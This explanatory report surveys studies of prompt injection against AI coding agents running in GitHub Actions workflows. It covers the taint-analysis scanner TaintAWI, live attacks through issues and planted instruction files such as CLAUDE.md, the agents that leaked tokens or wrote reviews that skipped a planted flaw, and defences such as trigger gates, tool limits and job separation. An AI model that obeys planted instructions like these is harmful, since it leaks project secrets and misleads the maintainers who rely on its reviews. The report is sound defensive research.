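TaintAWI uses taint tracking, also called taint analysis, as ARGUS did for script injection. It works from lists of sources (places where untrusted text enters), sinks (operations where that text could do damage) and sanitizers (checks that make a path between the two safe).

An ordinary tool that uses this method can follow an issue's title as the workflow copies it from one variable to another, but it can't trace how the title affects a language model's answer. The answer might be a single word, such as "urgent", that doesn't appear anywhere in the issue.

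If an outsider's text reaches any part of a prompt, TaintAWI treats the model's entire answer as tainted too and follows it through the rest of the workflow as if the outsider had written it. This rule deliberately overstates the outsider's influence, since most issues contain no planted instructions and most answers are what the maintainers wanted. But every part of a prompt can affect the answer, so the tool can't safely treat any of the answer as untainted.

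To apply the rule, TaintAWI needs a record of which of an action's inputs become part of a prompt and which of its outputs come from a model. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract these records from the settings and documentation of 1,033 actions. Two of the researchers then checked 100 of the records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions in full. They found that 453 of the 1,033 actions accept a prompt from the workflow and that 371 make a model's output available to later steps.

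TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph whose arrows show where each value can go. In OpenAI's labeller, one path runs from the issue body to the prompt. The rule extends that path to Codex's answer, then through the first job's output and the second job's environment variable to the command that applies the labels. TaintAWI reports Prompt-to-Agent when a tainted path reaches an agent's prompt, and Prompt-to-Script when the path continues through a model's output to an operation that can change something.

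Finally, the tool discards any path that an outsider can't use, for example because only maintainers can start the workflow. This step cut the number of workflows it reported from 881 to 519. TaintAWI analyzed all 13,392 workflows in a little over 12 minutes.

### What the search found

The researchers reviewed all 519 reports by hand and judged 496 (95.6%) exploitable. Other people had already reported 153 of these flaws, but the projects had not fixed them. The remaining 343 were new.

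"Exploitable" here means that an outsider can start the workflow and that no effective check keeps the outsider's text from reaching the agent or script. An attack may still fail the first time, because newer models ignore most planted instructions. Some workflows may also be hard to attack for reasons that aren't visible in the workflow file, such as missing secrets or runs that always fail.

Prompt-to-Script was far more common than Prompt-to-Agent, the pattern behind the best-known cases. Of the 496 workflows, 419 had Prompt-to-Script and 103 had Prompt-to-Agent, including 26 that had both. In 429 workflows, the outsider's text came from the title or body of an issue. In 391, the path led to an operation that changes something on GitHub, such as adding a label or comment. In 307, it led to a shell or another tool, and some workflows had both kinds of path.

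GitHub's AI Inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, was involved in 393 of the 496 flaws. The table compares it with four agents by the share of each one's workflows that had a confirmed flaw, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Action | Workflows that use it | Confirmed flaws | Share | Can limit who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
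| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| OpenAI's Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |

Part of AI Inference's share comes from a template. GitHub publishes workflows for projects to copy, and one of them used AI Inference to summarise each new issue and post the summary as a comment. That workflow used an expression to insert the model's answer directly into a shell command, the same mistake as in the title check from GitHub's documentation. If an issue led the model to write certain punctuation, the shell could run part of the summary as code.

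GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by having the shell read the answer from an environment variable, the repair that Lobacevski had recommended five years earlier. But 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI reported were still using the old version. Copying clearly spread the flaw in this case, and correcting the template did not fix the copies.

Comparing the overall rate of one in 27 with the one in 650 that ARGUS found for script injection can't show which mistake maintainers are more likely to make when they handle an outsider's text. ARGUS scanned workflows of every kind, including many that never read such text, while TaintAWI scanned only workflows that use AI actions.

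Many of the affected projects are also small. The 496 workflows belong to 440 repositories with 421,098 stars in total. (GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, so stars are a rough sign of popularity.) OpenAI's Codex repository has about 18% of those stars. Of the 343 new flaws, the researchers prioritized reporting the 187 in repositories that had at least one star or had successfully run a workflow. The other 156 were presumably in repositories with neither, so nearly half of the new flaws may be in projects that hardly anyone uses.

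On the other hand, the study dates from May 2026, and use of these actions has grown quickly. In September, a code search by Isbarov and colleagues returned almost six times as many files for Claude Code Action as the study had collected. The two searches used different methods, so the true growth may be smaller, but the number of workflows with the flaw could now be well above 496.

### How maintainers responded

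Of the 187 cases that Wang and colleagues prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a security problem. The researchers did not want to describe the flaws in public, so they first asked the maintainers of those repositories to add a security policy or a private contact.

The researchers sent full reports for the other 85 cases and had received 26 replies when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had fixed 21 of the flaws and accepted three more as valid. The other two replies came from OpenAI and Google, and the paper lists both companies as having acknowledged their flaws. Two of the repaired flaws received CVE numbers. A third was in a repository owned by OWASP, a non-profit known for its guides to software security.

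The paper lists none of the 26 replies as a rejection, which suggests that maintainers recognise the flaw once someone explains it, though projects that disagreed may not have answered. The silence in the other 59 cases is hard to interpret because a project may be abandoned, or its maintainers may have missed the report or needed more time. Cline's slow response to Khan showed that silence doesn't have to mean disagreement.

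### Why older scanners miss most of these flaws

Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same workflows. Two of them, Prompt Injection Scanner and a set of rules from Aikido, look for patterns that suggest prompt injection, such as an issue's title inside a prompt. The other two, ARGUS and CodeQL, use taint analysis but had no information about AI actions, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of prompt inputs to make the comparison fairer.

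Prompt Injection Scanner found 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws, CodeQL found 76, Aikido's rules found 73 and ARGUS found 66. Each tool found between 64% and 76% of the 103 Prompt-to-Agent cases, but none detected any Prompt-to-Script paths. ARGUS and CodeQL could follow a title into a prompt, but their analysis stopped there because they had no rule connecting the prompt to the model's answer.

When the researchers turned that rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 flaws, so the other 393 depend on it. That is also the number of flaws that involve AI Inference. The numbers match because AI Inference has no tools for an outsider to steer, so by the study's definitions it can't have a Prompt-to-Agent flaw. The 103 Prompt-to-Agent flaws must therefore be the 103 that involve other actions.

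Most of the gap between TaintAWI and the older scanners thus comes from how they treat the output of one simple action, so the gap looks easier to close than it would from the totals alone. GitHub maintains both AI Inference and CodeQL, so it is well placed to connect them.

The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 flaws come from its own reports, so it can't miss any of them, and flaws that only another scanner found aren't counted. The researchers also chose not to give ARGUS and CodeQL the rule about model output, because that would have meant rebuilding TaintAWI's main idea inside them. This is a fair way to show that the rule matters, but it doesn't show that CodeQL would do worse than TaintAWI with the same rule.

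As a partial check, the researchers examined 100 alerts from each of the other four scanners, all of which TaintAWI had not raised. Of these 400 alerts, 13 pointed to real flaws that TaintAWI had missed, mostly because its lists were incomplete or because it could not fully analyse a script. In total, the four scanners raised roughly 5,800 alerts that TaintAWI did not. If 13 in 400 is typical, TaintAWI missed up to about 190 flaws, though the real number is probably lower because several scanners may have flagged the same workflow. This check would not reveal flaws that all five tools missed.

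The same sample shows that the older tools would give a maintainer many false alarms. These tools each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts, compared with TaintAWI's 519, and about 97% of the sampled alerts did not lead to a flaw of this kind. Some of those may have pointed to other real problems, since the study excluded ordinary script injection. Even counting the confirmed flaws that the older tools did find, a maintainer using one to look for prompt injection would have to read roughly 9 to 15 alerts for each real case.

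### What GitHub's scanners now look for

GitHub has added several checks since the study. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a CodeQL query for "system prompt injection", in which untrusted text gets into the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The query checks JavaScript and TypeScript programs, and could help the developer of an action. But most of the unsafe connections that TaintAWI found are in workflow files, which are written in a different format.

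In October, GitHub expanded AI Scan, a group of features that use AI to look for security flaws. *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a version that checks proposed changes in languages CodeQL does not cover, including shell scripts. Two weeks later, *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) introduced a version that checks a whole repository, so it can also find existing flaws.

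GitHub's documentation page *AI Scan for pull requests* says that a feature separate from these two, AI applications scanning, detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. ("Indirect" means that the instruction is in material the model reads, such as an issue, and doesn't come from the model's user.) The page lists nine categories of flaw for AI Scan for pull requests, such as shell commands built from unsafe text and actions without a fixed version, but prompt injection isn't among them. The two features have to be turned on separately, and a maintainer who enables only AI Scan for pull requests could easily believe that it also detects prompt injection.

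AI Scan also uses a model to read other people's code, so an attacker might try to manipulate it too. Outsiders have fewer opportunities to do this because GitHub does not run the pull request version on changes from forks, and the scanner uses its own prompts instead of loading custom instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`. Its findings are advisory, so neither a false alarm nor a correct warning about a dangerous workflow can block a merge.

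### Most of the protection comes from the action

Of the 881 workflows in TaintAWI's results where an outsider's text had a path to an agent or a later script, 362 (41%) had an effective guard. Most of these guards are trigger gates, which restrict who can start the model, for example with a list of permitted users or a check that the person has write access.

Maintainers seldom wrote these guards themselves. In 335 of the workflows, the protection came at least partly from a setting built into the action. Only 56 workflows had an effective check of their own, and 29 of those also used the action's setting. Claude Code Action and Codex Action restrict access by default, so some maintainers of the protected projects may never have thought about restricting it.

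Only 21 of the 1,033 actions offer this kind of protection by letting a workflow restrict who can start the model. Among the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action do, and they have the lowest rates of confirmed flaws in the table above. The restrictions probably explain part of the difference, but projects also use the ten actions for different purposes. A coding agent can be useful even if only maintainers can start it, whereas a workflow that summarises new issues has to run when a stranger opens one.

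Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should restrict access by default, because workflow authors rarely add a check themselves. They raised this with Google, whose Gemini CLI Action had no such default. Google added the concern to its security guidance, but each maintainer must still add the check.

A trigger gate also controls only who starts the model, not whose text it reads. TaintAWI discards a path if an outsider can't start the workflow, even though a maintainer may start it on an issue that contains the outsider's text. The demonstrated attack on GitHub's Copilot depended on a maintainer assigning an ordinary-looking issue to the agent. Some of the 362 workflows that the study counts as guarded could be open to the same approach, and the total of 496 does not include them.

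## Which older controls held when tested on live workflows?

Wang and colleagues could tell from a workflow file whether the workflow had a trigger gate, but not how well its agent would withstand an attack. Isbarov and colleagues tested that by attacking real workflows, then adding controls and repeating the attacks.

### Attacks on temporary repositories

GitInject, the software built for the study, creates a new public repository for each run. It adds a workflow, source code and the secrets the workflow needs, then opens an issue or pull request containing the attacker's text. GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any other project. GitInject then checks what changed on GitHub, such as whether a token has appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository.

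The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations. Of these, 15 worked against at least one model, and every company's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. They ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs always had the same result.

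Ordinary code decided whether most attacks had worked, because an injection can't influence it. Some attacks were meant to make a reviewing agent overlook a problem. Ordinary code can't detect that, so a language model judged those attacks, and the researchers checked all the verdicts they reported.

The main tests cover only full automation, in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval.

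### Why simulated tests were misleading

Researchers often test agents in a simulator, which makes up the responses of the shell and other tools. This is faster than testing on GitHub, where a run takes one or two minutes. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with 69 live tests, 14 of which ended in a successful attack.

| Simulator | Real attacks missed, of 14 | False alarms, of 55 | Agreement with live tests |
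|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most attacks did.

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked things that a real runner has. For example, GitHub's checkout action leaves the job's token in a file unless the workflow turns this off, as Lobacevski pointed out in 2021. An agent in a simulator may obey an instruction to find the token, but the attack seems to fail because there is no file to read. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it did not reproduce the restrictions on programs and network connections that stop some attacks on a real runner.

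Live testing also showed that an attack that had looked serious did not work from a fork. A language model had suggested that text in a test log might make a repair agent attach a project's release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the agent never started from a fork because the workflow relied on information that GitHub leaves out for forks.

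These error rates are weak evidence of how accurate the simulators are in general. None was designed to imitate GitHub Actions, and the researchers chose six of the ten tasks in the comparison because those tasks depend on what a real runner contains. But a maintainer choosing controls for a workflow should be wary of results from a simulator that leaves out the runner.

### When a pull request brings its own instructions

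Coding agents look for an instruction file when they start. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. Maintainers use these files to explain a project's conventions, such as its code style or what a reviewer should check. The agent treats the files' contents as the owners' wishes.

An outsider can add or change such a file in a pull request. If the workflow fetches the proposed files before the agent starts, the agent may load the outsider's file as if the maintainers had written it. Isbarov and colleagues consider this attack, called configuration-file injection, the most serious kind they tested.

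Configuration-file injection is the attack most like a pwn request. In both, a workflow fetches an outsider's files and a program treats them as the project's own. A pwn request needs a build tool, test or script that runs the outsider's code. Configuration-file injection needs only an agent that reads the outsider's instructions, so it can succeed in a workflow that never builds or tests the proposed change. GitHub Security Lab's advice that fetched files are safe as long as they remain passive data is still correct, but an agent does not treat an instruction file as passive data.

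Isbarov and colleagues argue that this weakens the usual advice to choose `pull_request` over `pull_request_target`. An outsider's file can still mislead the agent under `pull_request`, even though that trigger keeps the outsider's code from running with the project's secrets.

The older advice still gives more protection than this suggests. An agent usually needs a key for a paid model, and GitHub withholds that key from a fork's pull request under the safer trigger, `pull_request`. Anthropic's current guide to its action, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, gives this as the reason its example review workflow for public repositories runs only on pull requests from branches in the same repository. The study's Claude and Codex workflows used `pull_request`, so an outsider working from a fork could not normally attack them unless the maintainers had supplied the key another way. The danger is greatest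 for projects that switch to `pull_request_target` to get automatic reviews of outsiders' work.

### How the models responded

The researchers tried similar attacks in the text of issues and pull requests and in instruction files. The table shows how many attacks worked against each model, excluding one meant only to run up a bill.

| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
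| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks in an instruction file. The difference seems to come from where the instruction appeared, not its wording. An attack that tried to steal the key for Google's models failed against all three Gemini models when the instruction was in the pull request's description, but worked against all three when the same instruction was in `GEMINI.md`.

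The researchers also had a model write ten new versions of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 worked in an instruction file, but none worked in a pull request's description. Instruction-file attacks also succeeded in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face, though the team tested only two attacks on those platforms, both against Claude Code. On Hugging Face, one of the two worked just as reliably in a pull request's description, so an agent's resistance to attacks in ordinary text may depend on how the platform presents that text.

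Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 show that a model can refuse instructions that the surrounding software presents as trustworthy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, obeyed both files, so a newer model is not automatically safer. The study did not include the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which may do better.

A model can also become too suspicious in resisting these attacks. Projects have instruction files because they want agents to follow them, so an agent that ignored every unusual request in one would be less useful. Once the software has loaded the file, the model usually has no way to identify who wrote it, but the software can check which branch the file came from.

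### What each control stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested the controls against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four were designed to steal credentials, four to mislead a review, and one to run up the project's bill for the model. The team also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a security flaw or noticing missing tests, to see how much each control interfered with useful work.

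| Control | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Useful tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not storing the token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| Known authors only | 0 | 4 |
| Advice-only permissions | 9 | 4 |
| Token off disk, fewer tools and no instruction files | 2 | 4 |
| The same three controls, plus known authors only | 0 | 3 |

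Not storing the token was the only control that had no drawback. Setting `persist-credentials: false` in the checkout step keeps the token out of the file that three of the attacks tried to read. The option is useful in any workflow that doesn't need the stored token, whether or not it has an agent. But it did not protect Google's model key, which the checkout step never handles, and it did not address misled reviews or the bill.

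Giving the agent fewer tools stopped all four attempts to steal credentials. The agent could still read the attacker's instruction but had no shell to carry it out. It also could no longer complete one task that needed the shell. This is least privilege, the old rule that a program should have only the access its job requires, and it worked even though the model could still be manipulated. Choosing which tools to allow still takes care, because a tool may do more than its name suggests, as Aikido found when Google's agent leaked credentials by editing an issue.

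Removing instruction files was the most effective control that still let outsiders use the agent. In the test, the workflow deleted every file ending in `.md` before the agent started. This stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, but did not stop the two that used the pull request's description or the one that increased the bill. It also keeps the agent from reviewing ordinary documentation, which often has the same extension.

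A rule that covers only one file extension may become outdated, because vendors decide which files their agents load. Google's and Anthropic's tools both now accept customisation in other formats, which the researchers did not test. A maintainer who lists the dangerous files may have to update the list when a vendor adds a feature.

Allowing only known authors stopped all nine attacks because they came from people outside the trusted list, so the agent never read their pull requests. The control doesn't make the agent harder to fool, and an attack through an instruction file that someone had already merged would still work. It also denies outsiders an automatic review, so for a project that adopted the agent to review outsiders' work, the score of four useful tasks out of five greatly overstates how useful the agent remains.

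Advice-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still worked by the study's measure, because the agent could leak a credential or post a misleading review. The control does stop the agent from merging harmful code by itself, a benefit the table does not reflect. A person who carefully checks the code before merging it could prevent most of the harm from a misleading review.

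Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three controls for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work. Two attacks still worked against the combination. One misled a reviewer through the pull request's description, and the other used a very long description to increase the project's bill. At the prices the team used, the long description cost the project $1.11 per pull request if the model complied and $0.32 if it refused. A workflow can limit this cost by checking the length of the text before calling the model.

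The results support a short list of controls better than they support any precise success rate. An attack with a 43% chance of working on each attempt would still fail five times in a row about 6% of the time, so five failures don't prove that a workflow is safe. Any of the tested products may also have changed since the researchers told the companies about the flaws.

### Reviews that go wrong without any tools

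In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw that could help an attacker guess a secret value. It also added an instruction file that excluded this kind of flaw from the review. Claude commented on unrelated matters and approved of the flawed part. Without the instruction file, it reported the flaw.

The attacker needed no credential, and the agent needed only its ordinary ability to post a review, so cutting the token's permissions would not have helped. Traditional monitoring would also have found nothing unusual, since the agent only read some files and wrote a comment.

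Misleading an agent that reviews code has no exact equivalent in script injection. An injected shell command does harm by taking an action, and a maintainer can often remove the permission or credential that action needs. This doesn't help when a misled agent does harm by leaving something out of its review. To notice the omission, a maintainer has to compare the review with the code, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

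A missing suggestion may do little damage if a maintainer treats the agent's review as suggestions and still reads the code. But if the agent's approval lets someone merge without a human review, one misleading instruction file could get the flaw into the project.

### How the vendors changed the handling of instruction files

Anthropic now handles instruction files more precisely than by deleting them all. Anthropic says the full version of its action replaces the contributor's configuration with the project's own before Claude starts on a pull request. On 5 April 2026, it extended this to a `CLAUDE.md` file in the repository's root folder, so the agent can follow the owners' conventions while reviewing an outsider's change. It is unclear whether the version that Isbarov and colleagues tested included this fix.

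The repair was incomplete at first because Claude Code can also load instruction files from subfolders. mahangu (2026), a GitHub user, pointed this out on 29 April and proposed a fix that would also restore those files. The proposal also covered the copies of the contributor's files that the action keeps for inspection, since the agent might otherwise have loaded them by mistake.

Only the full action restores the owners' configuration, while Anthropic's Base Action, a simpler component, leaves this to the maintainer. For workflows with credentials, Anthropic's *Security* advises against fetching an outsider's version into the main folder. The workflow can instead fetch the project's own version into that folder and put the proposed files in a subfolder for the agent to examine.

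Until April 2026, Gemini CLI trusted any folder it started in when it ran in an automated workflow, so it would load settings from a pull request without approval. Google's update that month requires the workflow to declare the folder trusted first, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The update also fixed an automatic mode in which Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on its tools. In that mode, the agent could run any command even if the maintainer had allowed only a single harmless one.

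The new trust setting doesn't inspect the files. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* tells maintainers whose workflows read outsiders' text to reduce the permissions and tools before declaring the folder trusted. The workflow's safety then depends on those limits instead of the folder check. Google's own example workflow allowed five shell commands when Isbarov and colleagues tested it, and Google has since replaced them with one tool for reading files.

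### Who may start the agent

A trigger gate can keep outsiders from starting an agent, which is how the known-authors rule stopped all nine pull request attacks. Cline's workflow had no such gate, so anyone could start it by mentioning the agent in a comment. In the study's attack, text in an issue got the agent to reveal the names of the owner's private repositories. Isbarov and colleagues recommend limiting that trigger to project members.

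By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action start only for people with write access. Claude Code Action also rejects bots unless the maintainer lists them. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises maintainers to rely on trusted events or explicit approval instead of letting everyone run the agent. Google recommends that a maintainer start each review by hand.

These gates worked less well once maintainers made exceptions for bots. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a study by a cloud security company, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions recognised an allowed bot by its name and didn't check whether it had access to the repository. A GitHub bot usually acts for an app, and anyone can create an app that opens issues in other people's public repositories, so a maintainer who allowed all bots also let in strangers. Allowing one named bot was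 also risky if someone else could register that name.

Wiz found a related problem with Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating a project's packages. Many projects trust Dependabot. An outsider could make GitHub record the bot as having triggered a workflow on the outsider's own pull request, so the gate checked Dependabot instead of the outsider.

OpenAI responded by removing Dependabot from the bots it trusts automatically and adding a more detailed setting. According to OpenAI's *Security*, maintainers must now list each additional trusted bot by name and can't use a wildcard. Anthropic kept its check, but its documentation now includes a warning that an allowed bot may have no access to the repository and a recommendation to list specific bots. The default gates did not fail in these cases, but maintainers who changed them had good reason to think they were making a much smaller exception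 than they were.

Some projects add a second check on who can start Claude. A workflow for TinyUSB, a software library hosted by Google's Pigweed project, starts Claude only for the repository's owner, members and collaborators. Because this rule is part of the workflow, GitHub skips the job for anyone else and never gives it the credentials, whereas Anthropic's own check runs after the job has started.

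The TinyUSB workflow also shows why a maintainer has to decide whom a gate should check. When an issue is opened, the workflow checks its author. It does not run when a maintainer assigns an existing issue, because the same check would reject an outsider's issue even though the maintainer had chosen to give it to the agent. Checking the maintainer instead would let the agent run and read the outsider's text. GitHub's Copilot was attacked through this kind of assignment.

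### What the agent can reach

An outsider's text may get past a gate, so a project also has to limit what the agent can do. Microsoft (2026) writes that an agent's tools, prompt and isolation from the rest of the machine become "part of the security perimeter". A maintainer therefore has to review these settings as carefully as the token's permissions.

Anthropic's action gives Claude no shell or GitHub access for an ordinary written prompt unless the maintainer grants it. But if the maintainer's prompt instead calls a skill, which is a stored set of instructions, the skill may grant tools of its own.

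Before Codex starts, OpenAI's action by default removes the agent's ability to use `sudo`, a command that lets a program act as the machine's administrator. An administrator can read the memory of other programs, where credentials may be stored. OpenAI also offers a read-only mode, which prevents changes, but warns maintainers not to rely on it alone to protect secrets. According to OpenAI, Codex still runs with high privileges in that mode and could read the model key if it could reach the right program's memory.

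Vendors recommend more caution when a maintainer opens an agent to the public. Anthropic calls this a significant security risk and suggests it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. It tells maintainers to use the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN, which expires when the job ends. An attacker might recover a permanent token a few characters per run, but this doesn't work when every run has a new token.

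That advice also avoids the broader permissions of Anthropic's GitHub app, which the action uses by default. Anthropic lists 13 permissions that a project accepts when it installs the app, but the action relies on only three. GitHub doesn't let a project accept just those three, so one that wants the smaller set has to create its own app.

Secrets can also reach an agent through seemingly unrelated steps. Wiz points out that some actions log in to a cloud service and leave a credential in a file on the runner. In its tests, a Gemini model that was cautious about ordinary GitHub secrets printed the contents of such a file in a public log. Wiz advises against putting such a login in the same workflow as an agent. Anthropic keeps detailed logs off by default because they can show what the agent read even if its final answer reveals nothing.

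### Credentials that expire

OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* notes that workflows often hold long-lived credentials for outside services. A stolen credential may work for months. Trusted Publishing avoids this through federated login, in which GitHub gives the job a signed statement identifying its workflow, and the outside service exchanges that statement for a credential that soon expires.

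Anthropic and Google support the same method for access to their models. Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* explains that with this method, maintainers store no secret in GitHub and don't have to replace keys by hand. This would help against an attacker who copies a project's stored secrets to use later, as probably happened with Cline's npm token.

Credential expiry gives less protection while the agent is running, because an attacker who controls the job may be able to request a new one. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a flaw of this kind that RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported in January 2026. An issue opened by a bot account could lead Claude to reveal the values its job uses to prove its identity to other services. An attacker could have exchanged those values for a token with write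 access to the repository. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran the same workflow, so the attacker might have been able to change code that thousands of other projects use. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days.

The permission to request an identity is therefore itself a privilege. A job that labels issues does not need to be able to prove to npm that it is the project's release workflow. The registry should accept only the workflow that publishes releases, and that workflow should not run an agent on strangers' text.

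### What a person's approval checks

GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a workflow before it runs on an outsider's pull request. Refusing approval blocks every attack in the study because the agent never starts, but an approved agent runs with the same tools and the same text as it would without the approval step. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treated approval as a different way of offering the service and did not score it.

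The protection depends on what the maintainer examines before approving. Someone who reads only the visible description may miss an instruction in a hidden comment or in a file far down the list of changes. Anthropic removes several kinds of hidden text from Claude's input, but warns that attackers may find new ways around the filter and recommends reading the raw text. Reading it takes time, and a maintainer who has read everything closely may have less need for an automatic review.

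Approval can also come after the agent has worked. When someone uses a comment to ask Claude for a change, Anthropic's action by default puts the code on a new branch and supplies a link, which a person has to use to open the pull request. GitHub treats Copilot's coding agent like an outside contributor, so workflows on its pull requests normally wait until someone approves them. This keeps code written by a manipulated agent from immediately running in a job with credentials. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that administrators could turn off the approval requirement, because waiting slowed down testing.

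Approval of the finished code offers little protection if the approver relies on a review that the attacker has influenced. The approver has to look at the change itself, especially any part that the agent's review doesn't mention. Approval also has to cover every way a project can publish, which Cline's approval step did not do.

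## Does separating analysis from privileged execution still work?

GitHub Security Lab's remedy for pwn requests uses two workflows. One runs a contributor's code without credentials, and the other acts on the saved results. A project can treat a language model the same way. One job, which has no write access and no secrets the model could reach, passes the untrusted text to the model. Ordinary code then checks the model's answer, and if the answer passes, a second job that can change the repository carries it out.

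Separating analysis from privileged execution limits the harm that the model's output can do, even if an outsider controls every word of it. The protection therefore depends on whether the jobs are really separate, not on how often attacks on the model succeed. Separation does not make those attacks any harder.

### What has to stay separate

The first job must not be able to write anything that the second job will load. Cline's shared cache and the folder shared by OpenAI's two Codex runs broke this rule. A self-hosted runner has the same problem if one job's files are still there when the next job starts. Only the model's answer should pass between the jobs, and the second job should read it as data and never run it.

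The model's answer also needs a fixed form, such as labels from a list, so that ordinary code can check all of it. If any part fails the check, it is safest to discard the whole answer and leave the issue for a person. The second job should get everything else it needs from GitHub, including the issue's number, which Google's example workflow took from the model.

The second job must also keep the stranger's text away from any model that can act. Suppose a maintainer adds a second model to reread each issue and confirm the label. If that model has write access, the stranger's instructions reach a model with more authority than the first. Giving the second model a summary doesn't solve this, because the summary may repeat the instructions. A second model is much less dangerous if it can only reject answers, because a stranger who fools it still has to get past the ordinary checks.

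Calling a commercial model requires an API key, so the first job usually needs at least one credential. If the model only returns text, the program that calls it can keep the key out of the prompt, and the model has no tool for finding it. An agent with a shell can search the machine it runs on, as researchers showed with Google's and GitHub's agents, so its key has to be kept off that machine.

### A labeller with 299 possible results

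Suppose a project has 12 labels and lets a model choose up to three of them for each new issue. There are 299 possible results, of which one has no labels, 12 have one, 66 have two and 220 have three. An outsider who completely controls the model can cause any of these results but nothing else. The second job won't post a credential or change a file, because none of the answers it accepts can trigger those actions.

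The worst of the 299 results matters more than how many there are. Some projects use a label such as "safe to test" to start a privileged run of a contributor's code. If that label is on the list, an outsider who fools the model may be able to approve their own pwn request. The list should include only labels that a maintainer would let strangers choose.

Even a label can carry a little information, since a choice among 299 results carries about eight bits, or roughly one character of text. If the model could see a secret, an outsider who opened enough issues might work it out from the labels. A short list of permitted answers slows such a leak, but the model still must not have access to secrets.

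The limit of 299 also depends on settings that a maintainer could easily misread. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for the checked outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows, describes separate limits on the number of labels per request (ten by default) and the number of requests (five by default). A maintainer who lowers only the first limit to three still allows 15 labels, enough to apply all 12. The table shows how the number of possible results grows, assuming the new issue starts without labels.

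| What the model may do | Possible results |
|---|---|
| Make one request for up to 3 of 12 labels | 299 |
| Make five such requests | 4,096 |
| Make one request, but choose which of 1,000 issues it applies to | 298,001 |
| Add an explanation in its own words | No useful limit |

The last row can occur in GitHub's product because a label request can include a written rationale, though maintainers can exclude that field. They can also list permitted labels by name or by pattern, and a pattern such as `team-*` will include labels created later. Maintainers can block labels too, and GitHub checks the blocked list first. One of GitHub's examples blocks every label that begins with a tilde, because projects often use such labels to start other workflows.

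### Comments and code changes

Ordinary code can check much less of a comment. By default, GitHub limits an agent to one comment with at most 50 links, and removes any hidden HTML comments from it. These rules prevent some kinds of abuse, but a program applying them can't verify that the comment is true or that it reveals nothing private. There are about 10^143 possible comments of just 100 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces. An outsider who controls the model could have the project's own account post a comment that passes every check of its form but tells users to turn off a security setting.

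A project can sometimes have the model choose a prewritten reply instead of writing its own. If maintainers write ten standard replies, such as a request for a log file, and let the model pick one or none, there are only 11 possible results. These replies will be less helpful than ones written for the specific issue, so this works best for questions that come up often.

Code changes are even harder to check, because knowing which files an agent changed and how many lines reveals little about what the new code does. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a precaution similar to the approval step for Copilot's pull requests: by default, a pull request from one of these agents does not start the project's automatic tests. Someone still has to read the code before merging it, and separating the jobs doesn't make that easier.

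### What GitHub built

GitHub Agentic Workflows builds this separation into the workflows it generates from a maintainer's settings and instructions. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall. GitHub says the agent uses outside services through a proxy, a separate program that holds the credentials so the agent doesn't see them.

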